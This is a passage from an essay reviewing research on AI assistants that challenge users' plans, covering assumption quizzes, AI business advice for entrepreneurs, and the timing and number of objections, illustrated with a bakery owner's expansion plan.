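An assistant could instead make people look for the assumption themselves. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), a team that includes the Sarkar who proposed the AI "provocateur", tested this with 214 people who reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks. GPT-4o had produced the material in advance, and three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Participants rated whether the plan and draft were ready to use, completed one of four exercises, then rated them again and wrote feedback:

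- **Assumption quiz:** pick a step in the plan and say what the AI assumed when it included that step, choosing from a list or writing an answer.
- **What-if question:** pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed.
- **Both:** do the quiz, then the what-if question.
- **Control:** click "Proceed".

Over-reliance here meant accepting a plan without noticing its planted error. It was least common among people who took the assumption quiz and most common among those who answered the what-if question. The difference between those two groups was statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from the control group, which did no exercise.

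A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, appears to contradict even this. In it, people who took the quiz had less than half the control group's odds of judging a plan correctly, although their unadjusted accuracy was the highest of the four groups. It also reverses the order of all four groups and makes the flawed plans look easier to judge than the sound ones. The most likely explanation is that the researchers swapped the codes for right and wrong answers, in which case the analysis would favour the quiz. The quiz is promising, but its benefit remains unproven until the researchers resolve this.

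The quiz at least seemed to take little extra effort. Overall mental workload was similar in all four groups, and people found the quiz less demanding than the two exercises together. People who took the quiz were also more likely than the control group to change their rating of whether the work was ready, though this difference was no longer significant after adjustment. A changed rating could mean either more or less trust in the plan.

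These people were reviewing an AI's plan for an assigned task, with a possible bonus for good feedback. The bakery owner would be reviewing their own plan, which they have probably wanted to carry out for months. Someone also has to write the choices for a multiple-choice quiz, and if the assistant leaves out the regulars, the owner has to think of them unaided.

*Assumption Harvesting* (Frank Cheng, 2026) describes eight students and early-career professionals who, before a workshop in Taipei, read an AI answer and then a list of the assumptions behind it. They could often tell which assumptions were fragile or would change the advice, but none described looking for such assumptions when they normally use AI. With so few people and no control group, this is weak evidence. If the finding holds up, an assistant that can't rank assumptions well could still help by listing a few and asking the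 plan's owner which would change the decision.

### AI advice in real businesses

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues ran a five-month experiment with 640 entrepreneurs in Kenya, giving a randomly chosen group access to a business assistant based on GPT-4. On average, access had no significant effect on revenue and profit. However, owners who had been doing well at the start gained just over 15%, while those who had been doing badly ended up about 8% worse off.

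The two groups of owners asked similar questions and received similar advice, but differed in which advice they chose and how they carried it out. In a later article, *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (2026), the same researchers put the weaker owners' loss at nearly 10% and attribute it to generic or misleading advice that those owners lacked the judgement to filter out.

The assistant gave advice, and the trial didn't test whether it should question people's plans. But people have to judge which objections matter, just as they do with advice. Suppose two bakery owners receive the same four objections, including the ones about flour and the regulars. One asks 50 customers where they would shop, then looks for another site. The other pays extra for a fixed-price flour contract and signs the lease, feeling that the risks are dealt with. Giving both owners more objections could widen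 the gap between them.

This makes it hard to say who would benefit most from an assistant that objects. Struggling owners may have the most unexamined assumptions, but they may also be the most likely to act on a bad objection or abandon a sound plan. GPT-4 is also an old model, and a newer one might give more specific advice. That would help struggling owners most if generic advice was the main problem, and less if they would still carry out the better advice badly.

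A more recent trial suggests that people may get better at this filtering with practice. *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (Globerson, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that Google Research and the charity NFTE ran in American summer schools for young entrepreneurs. Some students did six business tasks with AI teammates, powered by Gemini 3.1 Pro, which pushed back on their ideas and refused to do the work for them. The teammates could also propose a flawed product or make a false claim to see whether the student would challenge it. Other students did the same tasks alone on worksheets and could use any ordinary AI tool.

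The students with AI teammates scored significantly higher on their final business plans. Teachers or volunteer judges marked the plans using rubrics that NFTE had developed before the study. This is encouraging because the students wrote the plans after the practice, so they weren't just copying in corrections. But the students had also received scores and detailed feedback after every task, and the researchers can't say how much of the gain came from having to challenge a teammate. No one opened the businesses either, so a judge could reward a clear plan for a second bakery without knowing whether it would take its customers from the first.

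### When to object, and how often

The group experiments used quite different timing. Lee and colleagues had the AI intervene every eight messages so that each of the four people could speak about twice in between. One junior using the private channel found it hard to make a point at the right moment, because the AI's next turn could be eight messages away.

The city experiment had a tighter schedule, and GPT-4o's messages averaged 79 words, while a human facilitator's averaged nine. People rated GPT-4o as more distracting than the human, and some felt rushed.

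Córdova and colleagues timed the assistant's messages according to the conversation. After each new message, GPT-5 scored a summary, a prompt and a devil's advocate objection from 0 to 100 for how much each would help. If the highest score was above 70, the model wrote that type of message. If someone spoke in the meantime, the software discarded it and started again with the latest conversation. This seems a sensible way to avoid interrupting people, but no study varied only the timing, so the timing may not be why those groups did better.

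For someone planning alone, the important deadline is usually outside the conversation, such as the day they sign a lease. An assistant might therefore finish tidying the budget before raising a minor point, but mention the regular customers at once if the owner says they are signing the lease today.

There is even less evidence about how many objections to raise. In 2025, Lee and colleagues proposed that a moderate amount of challenge improves decisions and satisfaction, which encourages people to keep using the assistant. Too much would overload people, make them less satisfied and lead them to stop using it. Lee and colleagues say they haven't tested this model, but one senior in their study found the AI useful at first and less so as the discussion went on, and "kind of tended to ignore it".

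The best number depends on how well the assistant ranks its objections and how quickly the owner loses patience. These figures are invented:

| Objections shown | Chance they include the regulars | Chance the owner checks any given one | Chance the owner checks the regulars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| 3 | 80% | 40% | 32% |
| 10 | 95% | 10% | 9.5% |

Here three objections work slightly better than one, and ten work far worse, even though the list of ten is the most likely to include the fatal premise. If a better assistant put the regulars first 80% of the time and in its top three 95% of the time, the owner would check the regulars 48% of the time after a single objection and 38% of the time after three. Assistants should probably raise fewer objections as they get better at choosing what matters. To choose the number of objections properly, a developer would need to measure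 the third column with real owners.

### Feeling surer about the same plan

Checking a plan can make people more confident in it without improving it. In the study by Lee and colleagues, the juniors were more satisfied with the group's decision and thought it more feasible when the AI had argued against the majority, although the decisions hardly changed. They may just have been glad that somebody else disagreed with the seniors. A long list of risks could similarly reassure a bakery owner without making her plan any better.

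Ghosh and colleagues found that people who did both exercises rated them as more helpful than people who did only one, but were no better at spotting flawed plans than people who took only the quiz. A developer who relied on these ratings would therefore choose to use both exercises, which takes the longest.

Some rise in confidence is reasonable, since a check may improve the plan or rule out a danger. But if the plan stays the same, an informative check shouldn't make every owner more confident. In the earlier example, finding out what the regulars will do raises the second bakery's chance of success if they stay and lowers it if they switch, but the average over both cases is still 60%. If owners almost always feel surer about an unchanged plan after a check, most of that extra confidence is unjustified.

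Researchers could look for this by running the same check on both versions of the bakery plan and asking owners, before and after, how likely they think the plan is to succeed. Owners should become less confident when the shops are a mile apart, unless they change the plan or learn that the regulars will stay. When the shops are 20 miles apart, owners' confidence should hold steady or rise a little. If it rises equally in both cases, the check is only reassuring people.
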